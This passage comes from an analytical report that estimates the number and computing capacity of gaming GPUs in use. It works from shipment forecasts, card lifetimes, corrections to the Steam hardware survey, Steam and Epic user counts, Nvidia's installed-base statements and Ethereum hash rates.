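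More fundamentally, none of these studies measures retirement, which is probably how most gaming cards leave use. Goedecke distinguishes a chip's physical lifespan from its economic one, which ends when replacing it is more profitable than continuing to run it. Oak Ridge retired a working Titan in favor of a newer machine, Summit, but Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip introduced in 2020. Gamers decide by different criteria, such as whether a new game runs well and whether they can afford a faster card. Peddie describes most of the market as people who upgrade only when the improvement justifies the expense.

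### Inferring retirement from survey shares

The Steam hardware survey offers a way to measure retirement among gamers. Once makers stop shipping a generation of cards and shops have sold their stock, the number in use can only fall. If p is the generation's share of surveyed cards and n is the total number of cards in use, the generation has p × n cards left. The fraction that survives from one date to a later one is therefore

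(p<sub>2</sub> × n<sub>2</sub>) / (p<sub>1</sub> × n<sub>1</sub>)

Suppose a generation's share of cards in use falls from 20% to 12% in two years while the total number in use grows by 5%. The fraction of that generation still in use is 0.12 × 1.05 / 0.20, or 63%. Comparing only the shares gives 60%, which is too low because a growing total lowers an old generation's share even if nobody retires a card.

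That fraction can be converted into a mean lifetime. If the cards were on average three years old at the first date and five at the second, then S(5)/S(3) must equal 0.63. If lifetimes follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, the mean must be about 5.4 years. These numbers are invented, but the calculation works with real survey shares. Repeating it for several generations would show whether a normal or a Weibull curve fits better.

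The method is partly circular, because n depends on the lifetime it estimates. One solution is to guess a lifetime, calculate n at both dates, infer a new lifetime from the shares and repeat until the lifetime stops changing. Another is to divide one discontinued generation's change in share by that of a second, which cancels n and leaves only their relative survival.

The survey still covers a card after resale if the new owner also uses Steam. It does not cover cards in computers that no longer run Steam, even if they are still used for other work. It therefore measures how long cards stay in use for gaming among Steam users, who are not a random sample of owners. This is closer to the required quantity than any of the server figures.

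### Jon Peddie Research's forecasts of boards in use

Free reports from Jon Peddie Research (JPR) used to include a forecast of how many boards would be in use at the end of the forecast period. JPR predicted 119 million by 2028 in December 2024, 152 million by 2029 a year later, and 193 million by 2030 in its release for the second quarter of 2026. JPR does not say what lifetime it assumes, but it can be calculated with the steady-state rule.

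The December 2024 forecast is the easiest to interpret. Makers shipped 34.7 million boards in 2024, and JPR expected shipments to fall by 6% a year. Shipments over the next four years would then be 32.6, 30.7, 28.8 and 27.1 million, a total of 119.2 million. The forecast almost exactly equals this total, which implies a mean lifetime of about four years.

The table repeats the calculation for later releases, adding up shipments backward from the final year until the sum reaches the forecast. Because shipments in 2025 were far higher than JPR had expected, the calculation for releases from the third quarter of 2025 onward starts from the actual 2025 total and assumes a smooth change to the final level implied by the growth rate. For the two releases before that, it allows for a range of 2025 totals. Lifetimes are rounded to the nearest half year.

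| Data for | Boards in use, forecast (millions) | Final year | Change in shipments per year | Implied lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 119 | 2028 | −6.0% | 4 |
| Q4 2024 | 119 | 2028 | −4.3% | 4 |
| Q1 2025 | 130 | 2028 | −10.3% | 4.5 |
| Q2 2025 | 163 | 2028 | −5.4% | 5 |
| Q3 2025 | 152 | 2029 | −0.7% | 4 |
| Q4 2025 | 172 | 2029 | −5.9% | 5 |
| Q1 2026 | 183 | 2029 | −3.3% | 5 |
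| Q2 2026 | 193 | 2030 | −2.5% | 4.5 |

For the fourth quarter of 2025, Jon Peddie Research gives the final year of its forecast as 2029 in the headline and 2028 in the text. The headline is probably right, because projected shipments from 2025 to 2029 add up to 172 million.

Most of the increase from 119 to 193 million comes from higher shipments. The first forecast implied an average of about 30 million boards a year in its final years, and the last implied more than 41 million. JPR had expected tariffs to raise prices and cause a recession, but 2025 sales were about a third higher than the December 2024 forecast implied. The rest of the increase comes from a longer implied lifetime, which rose from 4 years to about 4.7 before rounding.

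Some revisions to the forecast are inconsistent with any fixed card lifetime. *PC AIB shipments follow seasonality, show nominal increase for Q4’24* (Peddie, 2025) kept the forecast at 119 million even though the expected decline in shipments had eased. Three months later, I-Connect007's *PC AIB Shipments Follow Seasonality, Show Nominal Increase for Q4’24* (2025) gave 130 million boards in use by the same year, although JPR now expected shipments to fall more than twice as fast. A steeper fall in sales should lower the number in use unless owners keep their cards longer.

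JPR may not be using a card lifetime. In three of the eight releases, the forecast is within 1% of total projected shipments over the forecast period, excluding 2024. If JPR adds up those shipments, the implied lifetime reflects the length of the forecast period and isn't evidence of how long people keep cards.

Two other JPR figures also make it doubtful that the forecasts measure cards in working computers. The release with the 193 million forecast gives the "penetration" of boards in desktop PCs as 130%. If that means boards in use divided by desktops in use, there would be only 148 million desktops in use, less than two years' supply at the 2025 rate of about 80 million desktop processors a year. Peddie also forecasts 3 billion PC GPUs of all kinds by 2029. With shipments of about 280 million a year and falling, that implies a lifetime of more than ten years, over twice that of boards.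 Integrated GPUs may last somewhat longer on average, but such a large gap suggests that the two forecasts used different methods.

Peddie left the forecast of boards in use out of the free release in November 2026.

### Boards in use under three lifetimes

The evidence does not justify a range for boards' average lifespan narrower than about 4 to 8 years. Four years matches the lowest JPR forecasts, and eight allows for moderate use followed by resale. The next table estimates how many of the boards shipped each year are still in use at the end of September 2026, assuming normally distributed lifespans with means of 4, 6 and 8 years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. It treats each year's boards as shipping in the middle of the year, so those from 2025 are 1.25 years old.

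Shipments come from the yearly totals in the previous section, with 39 million for 2019 and the placeholder of 46 million for 2017 and 2018. The speed column shows the average speed of each year's new boards as a percentage of the 2026 average, assuming that the average rises 20% a year.

| Year shipped | Boards shipped (millions) | Average speed | In use, 4-year mean (millions) | In use, 6-year mean | In use, 8-year mean |
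|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, first three quarters | 35.5 | 100% | 35.2 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| 2025 | 44.3 | 83% | 42.8 | 44.3 | 44.3 |
| 2024 | 34.7 | 69% | 30.5 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| 2023 | 31.0 | 58% | 21.4 | 30.0 | 31.0 |
| 2022 | 37.9 | 48% | 16.4 | 33.3 | 37.7 |
| 2021 | 49.0 | 40% | 9.9 | 33.9 | 47.4 |
| 2020 | 42.0 | 33% | 2.8 | 18.2 | 36.9 |
| 2019 | 39.0 | 28% | 0.6 | 7.9 | 27.0 |
| 2015 to 2018 | 182.0 | 13% to 23% | 0.1 | 3.9 | 33.0 |
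| **Boards in use** | | | **160** | **241** | **327** |
| **Capacity, in millions of average 2026 boards** | | | **118** | **153** | **179** |

Doubling the lifetime from 4 to 8 years roughly doubles the number of boards but raises total FLOP/s by only 52%, because the additional boards are mostly from 2022 and earlier, and the average board from those years is less than half as fast as a new one. Compared with the six-year case, a four-year lifetime lowers the count by 34% and capacity by 23%, and an eight-year lifetime raises the count by 36% and capacity by 17%.

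The size of this difference depends on how quickly cards improve. Nvidia's RTX 4080 is 64% faster than the RTX 3080, which came out about two years earlier, an improvement of about 28% a year. If the whole market improved that quickly, doubling the lifetime would add only 41% to capacity, compared with 72% if cards improved by 10% a year. The true effect may be closer to the higher figure, because owners probably keep the fastest cards of each generation longest, which would make the old cards still in use faster than the average for their year.

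The shape of the survival curve matters less. Replacing the six-year normal curve with a Weibull curve that has k = 2 and the same mean gives almost the same number of boards from the years in the table, about 242 million. Capacity falls by about 5%, because under the Weibull curve more new cards have been retired and more old ones are still in use.

The totals cover only desktop boards. If laptop GPUs add 50% to 60% and last equally long, the six-year case gives 360 to 390 million gaming GPUs. Laptop GPUs may have a different lifetime, since most owners have to retire the GPU with the rest of the machine.

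All three cases also assume that lifetimes stay the same from year to year, but high prices can lengthen them. If owners of five-year-old cards wait another year to replace them, more old cards stay in use even as shipments fall. An estimator can allow for this by raising the survival fractions for 2020 and 2021, the years to which the six-year case is most sensitive. Raising both fractions by 10 percentage points would add about 9 million boards to the count, but only as much computing capacity as about 3 million average 2026 boards.

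## Reading the mix of models from the Steam hardware survey

Converting the number of cards in use into computing capacity requires p(m), the share of those cards that are model m. The Steam hardware survey is the main public source for these shares.

### What Valve collects and publishes

Valve first ran the survey in March 2004 and has published monthly results since 2008, according to its *Now Reporting Monthly Trend Data* (2008). Steam picks users at random and asks them to take part. If they agree, it sends Valve a list of the computer's parts without linking it to the user's account, as Valve (2010) explained. Each computer is supposed to enter the survey at most once a year.

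The results are percentages of the computers surveyed. They cover every kind of graphics processor, so the table of video cards mixes desktop cards with laptop chips and integrated GPUs. Valve does not publish the number of computers surveyed, the countries they are in or the proportion of users who decline.

Random error is probably small. *Cheese talks to himself (about the Steam Hardware & Software Survey)* assumed in 2013 that 2.25 million people took part each month, and calculated a margin of error of about 0.065 percentage points for a share near 50%, where the margin is largest. A card with a 4% share would have a margin of about 0.03 points. The real sample could be much smaller, which would make close rankings less reliable. In November 2026 the RTX 5070 led the RTX 3060 by 0.11 points, which is distinguishable from chance only if the sample exceeds about 230,000 computers.

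Larger errors come from which computers Steam samples and how it identifies their parts. Cheese quotes a 2012 notice in which Valve admitted that a bug had kept the survey from ever running on new computers. Until Valve found the bug that March, the results described an aging set of machines.

### The most common models in 2026

The RTX 5070 was the most common card in November 2026, on 3.68% of all surveyed systems, and the RTX 3060 was second with 3.57%, according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). AMD's most common discrete card, the RX 9070 XT, was on 1.68%.

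*8月Steam硬件调查* (吕, 2026) lists a full top ten for August, and *2026年6月Steam硬件调查 三款RTX 50系列显卡进入前十* (吕, 2026) lists one for June. The July column below shows the August shares minus the monthly changes.

| Model | June 2026 | July | August | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 3.88% | 3.88% | 3.92% | 3.89% |
| RTX 4060 (laptop) | 4.02% | 3.64% | 3.84% | 3.83% |
| RTX 5070 | 3.29% | 3.62% | 3.77% | 3.56% |
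| RTX 4060 | 3.65% | 3.63% | 3.60% | 3.63% |
| RTX 3050 | 3.23% | 3.22% | 3.21% | 3.22% |
| RTX 5060 | 2.81% | 3.03% | 3.16% | 3.00% |
| RTX 5060 (laptop) | 2.48% | 2.19% | 2.66% | 2.44% |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 2.26% | 2.40% | 2.55% | 2.40% |
| GTX 1650 | 2.63% | 2.61% | 2.49% | 2.58% |
| RTX 4060 Ti | 2.41% | 2.36% | 2.37% | 2.38% |

These top ten models make up less than a third of the August sample, so an estimate based on them alone would leave out most of the hardware. Nvidia's newest generation, the RTX 50 series, accounted for 17.88% of systems that month, and AMD's competing RX 9000 series accounted for 2.48%.

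The most recent split by maker, for May 2026, is 72.42% Nvidia, 19.13% AMD and 8.05% Intel, according to 3DM's *RTX 3060还在统治Steam RTX 5070杀进前五* (2026). AMD's and Intel's shares include integrated GPUs, so they can't be compared with shares of the graphics card market.

Articles do not always report figures from the same series. For September 2026, Schroth's *September Steam Survey* (2026) puts the RTX 5070's share at 5.86%, but WinFuture's *Steam-Hardware-Umfrage* (2026) puts it at 6.15%. The first figure is from Valve's combined table. The second apparently covers only Windows computers, and would be higher because few Macs and Linux computers contain the card. The June to August figures above fit the Windows series.

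Mixing the two series can make a rise look like a fall. Schroth (2026), in *November Steam Survey*, puts the RTX 5070 at 3.78% in October, while TechPowerUp puts it at 3.68% in November. Within the combined table, however, TechPowerUp reports a rise of 0.12 points.

### Surges of Chinese-language computers

In some months, the share of sampled computers set to Simplified Chinese, the written form used in mainland China, jumps suddenly. The first surge that Valve explained began around August 2017. GamingOnLinux's *the steam hardware survey had some flaw causing cyber cafes to be* (2018) reprints the company's notice. The Steam program itself tracked whether a computer had already taken part that year, but the way internet cafés in Asia managed their hardware defeated this check. Valve did not give details, but one likely cause is that many cafés regularly restore their computers to a clean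 state, which would erase any record of an earlier survey.

Valve counted the same internet café computers repeatedly for seven months before it fixed the fault in April 2018. That month, Simplified Chinese's share fell by 21.89 percentage points and Windows 7's by 20.9, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *AMD's Ryzen CPUs fight back in Steam's April hardware survey*. Valve apparently left the earlier results uncorrected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Valve Fixes The Steam Hardware Survey* (2018), so anyone using the survey's history should leave out August 2017 to March 2018.

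The fix may have been incomplete. In 2019 AMD executive Scott Herkelman said café logins still caused the survey to understate AMD's share (Tyson, *AMD says Steam Hardware Survey miscounts processor data*, 2019). Herkelman had a commercial motive, but later surges in the share of surveyed users with Simplified Chinese as their language make the complaint credible. That share jumped by 25.35 points to 51.63% in March 2023, and *the latest steam survey had a huge surge of simplified chinese* (GamingOnLinux, 2023) reported that Valve let the figure stand. The share rose by 20.88 points in February 2025 (HotHardware, *Steam's New Hardware Survey Shows Big Changes To GPU, RAM And OS*, 2025).

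The largest of these jumps came in February 2026, the month of the Lunar New Year. The RTX 5070's share had risen from 1.88% in October 2025 to 2.87% in January, then reached 9.42% in February. The share of respondents using Simplified Chinese rose by 30.74 points to 54.60%. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's RTX 5070 leaps to top of the Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) suggested that Chinese players had more time for games during the holiday, and that new regional prices on Steam might have attracted more of them. In March the RTX 5070's share returned to 2.87%.

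A smaller surge followed in September. That month's language share comes from DoNews' *Steam 9月调查* (2026), a machine-generated news brief whose RTX 5070 figure matches Schroth's. The card shares in the table appear to be from the Windows series.

| Month (2026) | Systems set to Simplified Chinese | RTX 5070 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 23.9% | 2.87% |
| February | 54.6% | 9.42% |
| August | 24.0% | 3.77% |
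| September | 31.4% | 6.15% |
| October | 22.0% | 3.78% |

海是天的倒影 (2026) attributed the September peak to people playing in internet cafés during a holiday (*Steam 10月硬件调查*). Both surges vanished within a month, which rules out a wave of purchases, since buyers would not have discarded their new cards so soon.

### Reweighting the February survey

Reweighting gives each group of respondents the weight it has in a normal month. Let w be the Chinese-language fraction of the sample, c a card's share among those computers, and e its share among all others. The published share is then

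p = w × c + (1 − w) × e

Valve publishes p and w, but not c or e. An estimator can try to solve for both from two months of data, assuming that neither changed in between. For the RTX 5070 in January and February 2026, in percent:

2.87 = 0.239c + 0.761e

9.42 = 0.546c + 0.454e

The solution is c = 19.1% and e = −2.2%. A negative share is impossible, so the Chinese-language computers that joined the sample in February must have differed from those already in it. August and September also give a negative share.

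A better model treats the February sample as a normal month plus a block of extra computers, all set to Simplified Chinese. To raise the language's share from 23.9% to 54.6%, the block must make up (54.6 − 23.9) / (100 − 23.9), or 40%, of the sample. If none of the extra computers had a certain card, that card's share should have dropped to 60% of its normal level.

TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 3060 reclaims top spot and RDNA 4 finally appears* (2026) lists the February and March shares of 25 cards, which can be used to test this prediction. The last column below shows what share of the extra computers must have had each card, assuming March was a normal month.

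| Model | February | March | February ÷ March | Implied share of extra computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 2.45% | 4.04% | 0.61 | 0.1% |
| RTX 3050 | 1.89% | 3.14% | 0.60 | 0.0% |
| GTX 1650 | 1.64% | 2.74% | 0.60 | 0.0% |
| RX 6600 | 0.53% | 0.88% | 0.60 | 0.0% |
| RTX 5070 | 9.42% | 2.87% | 3.28 | 19.1% |
| RTX 5060 | 6.72% | 2.42% | 2.78 | 13.1% |
| RTX 4060 | 7.46% | 3.92% | 1.90 | 12.7% |
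| RTX 4060 Ti | 5.60% | 2.50% | 2.24 | 10.2% |
| RTX 4070 | 4.58% | 1.90% | 2.41 | 8.5% |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 4.28% | 1.67% | 2.56 | 8.1% |
| RTX 4070 Super | 3.19% | 1.59% | 2.01 | 5.6% |

The first four cards fell to almost exactly 60% of their normal share, so the extra computers contained almost none of them. Seven newer models accounted for about 77% of the extra computers, compared with 17% of the March sample. We would expect this pattern from internet cafés that buy many identical machines, though we can't tell from the numbers whether Valve counted each machine once or many times.

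Removing the extra computers from the February results only gives back the March figures used to describe them. September offers a fairer test. The rise in Simplified Chinese that month implies a block of 9.8% of the sample. If 19.1% of those computers had an RTX 5070, as in February, the corrected share is

(6.15 − 0.098 × 19.1) / (1 − 0.098) = 4.7%

The months on either side were at 3.77% and 3.78%, so the correction removes only about three fifths of the jump. To explain all of it, 28% of the extra computers would have to have had an RTX 5070. Cafés may have bought more of these cards since February, or the sample may have changed in ways that the language share does not capture.

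Dropping an outlier month is therefore safer than correcting it, as long as normal months surround it. A simple rule is to drop any month when the share of Simplified Chinese differs from its usual level by more than five percentage points. If language data is missing, using the median share across months works nearly as well. From June to October 2026, the RTX 5070's median share was 3.77%, while its mean share was 4.12% because the September surge raised it.

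Averaging the remaining months smooths out smaller fluctuations, such as those of the RTX 5060 laptop chip, which fell from 2.48% to 2.19% and then rose to 2.66% over the summer. It also understates how common a new card is. The RTX 5070's three-month average is 3.56%, about 6% below its August share. For an estimate at the end of September 2026, the average of August and October is a good compromise.

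Even without these months, it is unclear how much weight China should have. A count of cards in use should include each card in an internet café once. Tyson cites a 2015 figure of 146,000 internet cafés in China with 20 million daily users, or about 137 customers per café per day. One computer can serve several customers a day, so counting logins would inflate the cafés' share, but ignoring the cafés would leave out a large number of fairly new cards.

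### Wrong memory sizes and missing AMD cards

In February 2026 Valve said it had fixed a fault in how Steam reported the memory of some graphics cards, according to PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings* (2026). For computers with more than one graphics processor, Steam now reports the one with the most memory.

The new rule should usually select the discrete GPU in a gaming laptop. It could fail where an integrated GPU borrows system memory and reports more than the discrete Nvidia chip's 8 GB. The RTX 4060 laptop chip remained near the top of the table all summer, so the survey evidently still records many such laptops correctly.

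The memory figures remain unreliable. In July 2026, 16 GB became the most common size at 25.90%, though most of the leading cards had less. HotHardware suspected that Steam was including integrated GPUs that share system memory, or mistaking system memory for graphics memory. In November, 8 GB and 12 GB each gained about 8 points and 16 GB lost 9.28, but TechPowerUp found no matching change in the table of models. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) gives 35.01% for 8 GB, 20.81% for 12 GB and 17.07% for 16 GB that month. The memory of cards in use can be estimated more reliably from the model names, although the table does not separate the 8 GB and 16 GB versions of the RTX 5060 Ti.

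AMD's cards are harder to identify. The RX 9070 XT went on sale in March 2025 but had no row of its own until the May 2026 survey, when it appeared with a 1.35% share, according to Tom's Hardware's *Radeon RX 9070 XT finally appears in Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). The plain RX 9070, which is far less common, had already entered the top 100 in December 2025, according to PCGamesN's *AMD GPUs fight back*.

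A Tom's Hardware reader explained why slow sales could not account for this. Valve gives a model its own row once its share passes some threshold, and the smallest rows are near 0.17%. A card that had just passed the threshold would enter at about that share, but the RX 9070 XT entered at eight times that. The reader noted that the generic row "AMD Radeon(TM) Graphics" lost about 1.5 points in the same month. The survey had probably been counting the card in that row, along with AMD's integrated GPUs.

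After May, the survey no longer seems to understate AMD's newest cards. In August, AMD's RX 9000 series made up 12% of the combined total for the RX 9000 and Nvidia's RTX 50 series. Jon Peddie Research's shipment figures for the second half of 2025 imply a share of at most 8% for AMD. Nvidia's total in the survey includes laptop chips, and the gap would be wider without them. AMD's customers may be unusually likely to use Steam, or Jon Peddie Research may underestimate AMD's share.

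For the months before May 2026, an estimator can move 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points from the generic row to the RX 9070 XT, and less for earlier months, when fewer people had bought the card. The generic rows may still include older AMD cards, but no published figure shows how many.

### Removing integrated graphics and dividing up "Other"

The formula uses each model's share of discrete GPUs, but the survey gives its share of all computers. Removing the integrated GPUs and dividing each remaining share by the sum of the remaining shares converts the survey's figures to shares of discrete GPUs.

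Nvidia's GPUs in the survey are nearly all discrete, while Intel's are mostly integrated. AMD's 19.13% combines graphics cards with integrated GPUs in ordinary laptops and handheld game computers, in an uncertain proportion. If all of AMD's share were integrated, 72.4% of computers would have discrete GPUs, and the RTX 3060's 4.02% share in May would become 5.6% of discrete GPUs. If all of it were discrete, those figures would be 91.6% and 4.4%.

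The full table narrows this range, because many integrated GPUs have recognizable names. Sales data can also narrow it, but less precisely. If AMD made a tenth of the discrete GPUs in use, about 80% of computers would have a discrete GPU, and the RTX 3060 would make up 5.0% of those GPUs. The choice of estimate does not change the proportions among Nvidia's models, so its effect on average speed depends only on how fast AMD's cards are compared with Nvidia's.

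The "Other" row combines every model below the threshold. It held 9.25% of systems in mid-2026, according to figures another reader posted under the Tom's Hardware article. Leaving the row out and rescaling the remaining shares assumes that its cards are, on average, as fast as the named ones. Many are probably slower, since old models drop into "Other" as owners retire them, but the row also includes new models that few people have bought yet.

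Suppose named discrete GPUs are in 75% of computers, and everything in "Other" is a discrete GPU half as fast as the average named one. Including "Other" then lowers the average speed by about 5%. The true effect is likely smaller because some of the GPUs in "Other" must be integrated. Cheese noted that in March 2013 Valve lowered the threshold for listing a GPU by name, so "Other" shrank that month without any change in what people owned.

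### Cards that the survey misses

The survey only reaches computers on which someone uses Steam. It misses players who use only alternatives such as GOG and the Epic Games Store, which Izaak names in *Steam Hardware & Software Survey Results and what they mean*. Many popular free games run well on modest hardware, so the missing computers probably have slower cards on average. If so, the survey makes the mix look faster than it is. Undercounting old computers on which people rarely open Steam would cause an error in the same direction.

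Players in mainland China often start the biggest online games from programs other than Steam. Leaving out café computers makes the mix of models look older, judging by how new the extra machines of February 2026 were. Home computers in China that never run Steam may have slower cards, but there is no comparable evidence about them.

Cards bought for work bias the mix in the opposite direction from the missing free-game players. Small AI companies' servers and film studios' rendering computers are unlikely to run Steam, and their buyers tend to want the fastest cards with the most memory. The survey therefore understates the share of cards such as the RTX 5090, which was about 0.42% in March according to The FPS Review's *Trends from the March 2026 Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). It also misses second cards, because Steam reports only one graphics processor per computer.

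| Missing from the survey | Effect on the estimated mix |
|---|---|
| Players who use only other stores | Probably too fast |
| Old computers that rarely run Steam | Too fast |
| Internet cafés in China that do not use Steam | Too slow |
| Home computers in China that do not use Steam | Unknown |
| Cards used for AI, rendering or mining | Too slow |
| Second cards in one computer | Probably too slow |

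### Whether the survey is good enough

Some critics consider the survey unusable. Club386's *Valve's latest Steam Hardware Survey is massively out of whack* (2026) called the February 2026 data "dubious at best" and asked Valve to publish the sample size and a breakdown by region. Herkelman argued that the survey exists to show game developers general trends and does not track market share. In a 2026 argument among Tom's Hardware readers, one pointed out that a sample of a million or more would make random error tiny, and another replied that a large sample is meaningless if it does not represent the population.

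A large sample can still be biased. February 2026's sample may have been enormous, yet the RTX 5070's measured share more than tripled that month. But an unrepresentative sample can be useful if its bias is stable. The RTX 5070 had the same share in January and March 2026, and nearly the same share in August and October, although its share surged in the month between each pair. In normal months, the survey seems to measure popular Nvidia cards consistently, even if Steam users differ from other owners.

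The survey's consistency makes it suitable for following trends over several months. Using it to estimate each model's share also requires assuming that cards outside Steam are similar to those inside. An error in this assumption has a limited effect on the estimate of total capacity. If a fifth of all gaming GPUs were outside Steam and only half as fast, the true average speed would be 10% lower than the survey implies. The assumed lifetime of the cards has a much larger effect.

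## Checking the count against user numbers, company statements and network measurements

Shipments imply that between 240 million and 520 million gaming GPUs are in use, including those in laptops, depending on how long a GPU is assumed to last. Counts based on other data could narrow this range. The most useful one starts from the number of people who play games on Steam.

### Steam users with a discrete GPU

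Valve's last official user figures are for 2021, when Steam had 132 million monthly and 69 million daily users, according to PC Gamer's *Steam had 69 million daily users in 2021* (2022). Valve's review of 2025 gave no newer figures, according to GamingOnLinux's *Valve reconfirm the Steam Frame, Steam Machine and Steam Controller are due* (2026). The games analyst Carless estimated the current number of users in two ways in *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?* (July 2026).

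The first uses a figure that Valve publishes under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Steam had about 31.1 million monthly users in the EU in the second half of 2025. Carless put the EU's share of Steam's download traffic at 15.7%, after subtracting the United Kingdom, Norway and other non-members from the total for Europe. If the EU has the same share of users as of traffic, Steam has about 198 million monthly users worldwide (31.1 million / 0.157).

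This assumes that Steam users in the EU download as much as those elsewhere. If they download 20% more than average, the worldwide total would be 238 million, and if they download 20% less, it would be 158 million. A comparison with the Steam hardware survey suggests that the error is smaller. The same method gives China 48 million users, or 24% of the total, and about 24% of the computers in the survey are set to Simplified Chinese in normal months.

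Carless's second method scales the 2021 figure by the growth in concurrent users, from about 25 million to about 40 million, which gives 210 million monthly users. Comparing annual peaks gives the same result for late 2026. The 2021 peak was 27.4 million, and *Steam Sets a New Online Record With 43.5 Million Users* (Kicevski, 2026) reports a record 43.5 million on October 11.

Growth in users online is an imperfect guide to growth in monthly users, because many people leave Steam running in the background. GameDev Reports' *Valve*, a summary of a talk by the company, gives a peak of 42 million users online but only 13.9 million in a game. If 80% of those players had a discrete GPU, about 11 million discrete GPUs were running Steam games at the peak.

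Multiplying 200 million users by the roughly 80% of surveyed computers with a discrete GPU gives 160 million. But this treats each user as one computer, and leaves out everyone who plays elsewhere. A fuller version is

n = U × d × g + x

where U is the number of monthly Steam users, d is the number of computers per user, g is the share of computers with a discrete GPU, and x is the number of discrete GPUs belonging to players who do not use Steam.

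Shared computers, such as those in internet cafés, and duplicate accounts lower d. TheGamer notes that some people have several Steam accounts. People with several computers raise d. In the talk, held on March 10, 2026 (PCGamesN, *Valve claims over 5,000 Steam games earned more than $100,000 last year*, 2026), Valve said that more than half of active users in 2025 played on more than one device. That implies an average of at least 1.5 devices per user over the year. The average for a single month should be lower, since someone who replaced a computer in June used two that year but only one at a time. In addition, many second devices are handhelds with integrated graphics. A value of d between 0.9 and 1.3 seems reasonable.

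The Epic Games Store's user numbers give some idea of x. Epic Games (2026) reports an average of 67 million monthly PC users in 2025, with a record 78 million in December, but does not say how many also use Steam. If half do, and 60% of the rest have a discrete GPU, Epic adds about 20 million GPUs. Epic's figure of more than 317 million "total PC players" is unsuitable here because it is four times the December record, so it evidently includes people who have stopped playing.

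Microsoft's PC games store probably adds little to the count. Microsoft's *Information on Average Monthly Active Recipients of Service in the European Union* gives it about 3 million users, a tenth of Steam's figure for the same six months. Players who use only publishers' own programs could add more.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly Steam users (U) | 190 million | 200 million | 210 million |
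| Computers per user (d) | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Share with a discrete GPU (g) | 72% | 80% | 90% |
| GPUs of players outside Steam (x) | 10 million | 25 million | 50 million |
| **Discrete GPUs used for games in a month** | **133 million** | **201 million** | **296 million** |

The values for d and x are mostly judgment, and d affects the result more. In the middle case, raising d from 1.1 to 1.3 adds 32 million GPUs. The result covers only computers on which someone opened a game or game store that month. It misses cards used only for work, second cards in one machine, and the cards of gamers who were inactive that month, so it should be lower than the number of cards in use.

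### Nvidia's statements about its customers

Nvidia makes most gaming GPUs and has announced several times how many are in use. Most of these figures cover only RTX GPUs, the line Nvidia introduced in 2018 with special hardware for ray tracing (simulating the paths of light), so they exclude older GTX cards.

| Date | Nvidia's wording | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2020 | "200 million active gamers" | People |
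| January 8, 2024 | "over 100 million of its RTX GPUs" | GPUs |
| January 2024 | "installed base of 100 million GPUs" | GPUs |
| January 2024 | "Over 50 million devices" | RTX laptops |
| February 2024 | "installed base of over 100 million RTX AI PCs" | Computers |
| 2025 or later | "installed base of over 100 million RTX AI PCs worldwide" | Computers |
| March 16, 2026 | "hundreds of millions of GPUs and computing systems" | All hardware that runs CUDA |

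Only the first statement is about people, and it has the weakest source. A forum post by erek quotes a Wccftech article about remarks by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The post has no visible date, but according to the article, AMD had yet to demonstrate ray tracing publicly, which suggests 2020 or slightly earlier. The figure covers all of Nvidia's GeForce gaming brand, including GTX cards. It may differ from the number of cards, because people can share a card or own more than one.

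The next statements use different units. In a press release, Nvidia (2024) counted GPUs, as it did in a blog post from the same trade show that also gave the figure for laptops. In the financial results that followed, it used the same number for PCs. The difference is small, because few gaming computers contain two RTX cards. Nvidia did not explain in any of these statements whether it added up sales or counted computers running its software. The distinction matters less for RTX than for older products, because even the oldest RTX cards were only about five years old in early 2024.

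The figure is probably well below the true number. Makers shipped about 160 million boards from 2020 to 2023. If Nvidia's share was 80%, as it was in 2022, it supplied about 128 million of them. But subtracting 50 million laptops from 100 million GPUs leaves only 50 million desktop cards. GTX cards and retirements explain some of the difference. Rounding may explain more of it, because both numbers are minimums.

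The laptop figure also tests the assumption that makers ship 50% to 60% as many laptop GPUs as desktop boards. Taken literally, Nvidia's numbers imply as many RTX laptops as RTX desktop cards. If the laptop figure was accurate but the true total was about 140 million, the ratio would be 56%, within the assumed range. Nvidia's statements don't rule out the assumed ratio, but they suggest it is more likely too low than too high.

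Nvidia kept using the number long after it was out of date. In a report on an event featuring the RTX 50 series, which went on sale in 2025, Newsbytes.PH still gave it as "over 100 million" RTX PCs. Makers shipped 114.5 million boards from January 2024 to September 2026. If Nvidia's GPUs were on 90% of those, it would have added about 160 million GPUs including laptops, nearly all of them RTX. After retirements, about 240 million RTX GPUs would be in use if the mean lifetime is six years, or 190 million if it is four. This is only partly an independent check because most of the total comes from shipments.

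Huang's latest figure is too broad to check the count of gaming GPUs. According to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of a keynote speech, it took 20 years to build up "hundreds of millions" of GPUs and systems that run CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing. That total includes workstation cards and data center accelerators. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026 gives no number of gaming users or gaming cards.

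### Cards that mined Ethereum

Cryptocurrency mining produced an unusually direct measurement of GPUs at work. Until September 15, 2022, people earned the currency Ethereum by competing to add blocks of transactions to its public record. Their computers made guesses, called hashes, until one met a target. The network set the target so that a new block appeared every 13 to 14 seconds, and anyone could calculate the total guessing rate:

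total hash rate = average hashes needed per block / average seconds between blocks

Shortly before mining ended, a block took roughly 12 × 10<sup>15</sup> hashes, which implies a rate of about 900 trillion hashes a second. The peak rate earlier that year was about a quarter higher.

A card's Ethereum hash rate depended mainly on its memory bandwidth. Each hash required 64 reads of 128 bytes, or 8,192 bytes in all, so dividing the bandwidth in bytes per second by 8,192 gives the card's approximate maximum hash rate. The figures in the last column of the table are based on the assumption that specialized mining machines, which are not GPUs, produced 20% of the hashes.

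| Typical card | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes/s) | Million hashes/s | Cards needed for the whole network | Cards after removing specialized machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RX 580 (2017) | 256 | 31 | 29 million | 23 million |
| RTX 3060 Ti (2020) | 448 | 55 | 16 million | 13 million |
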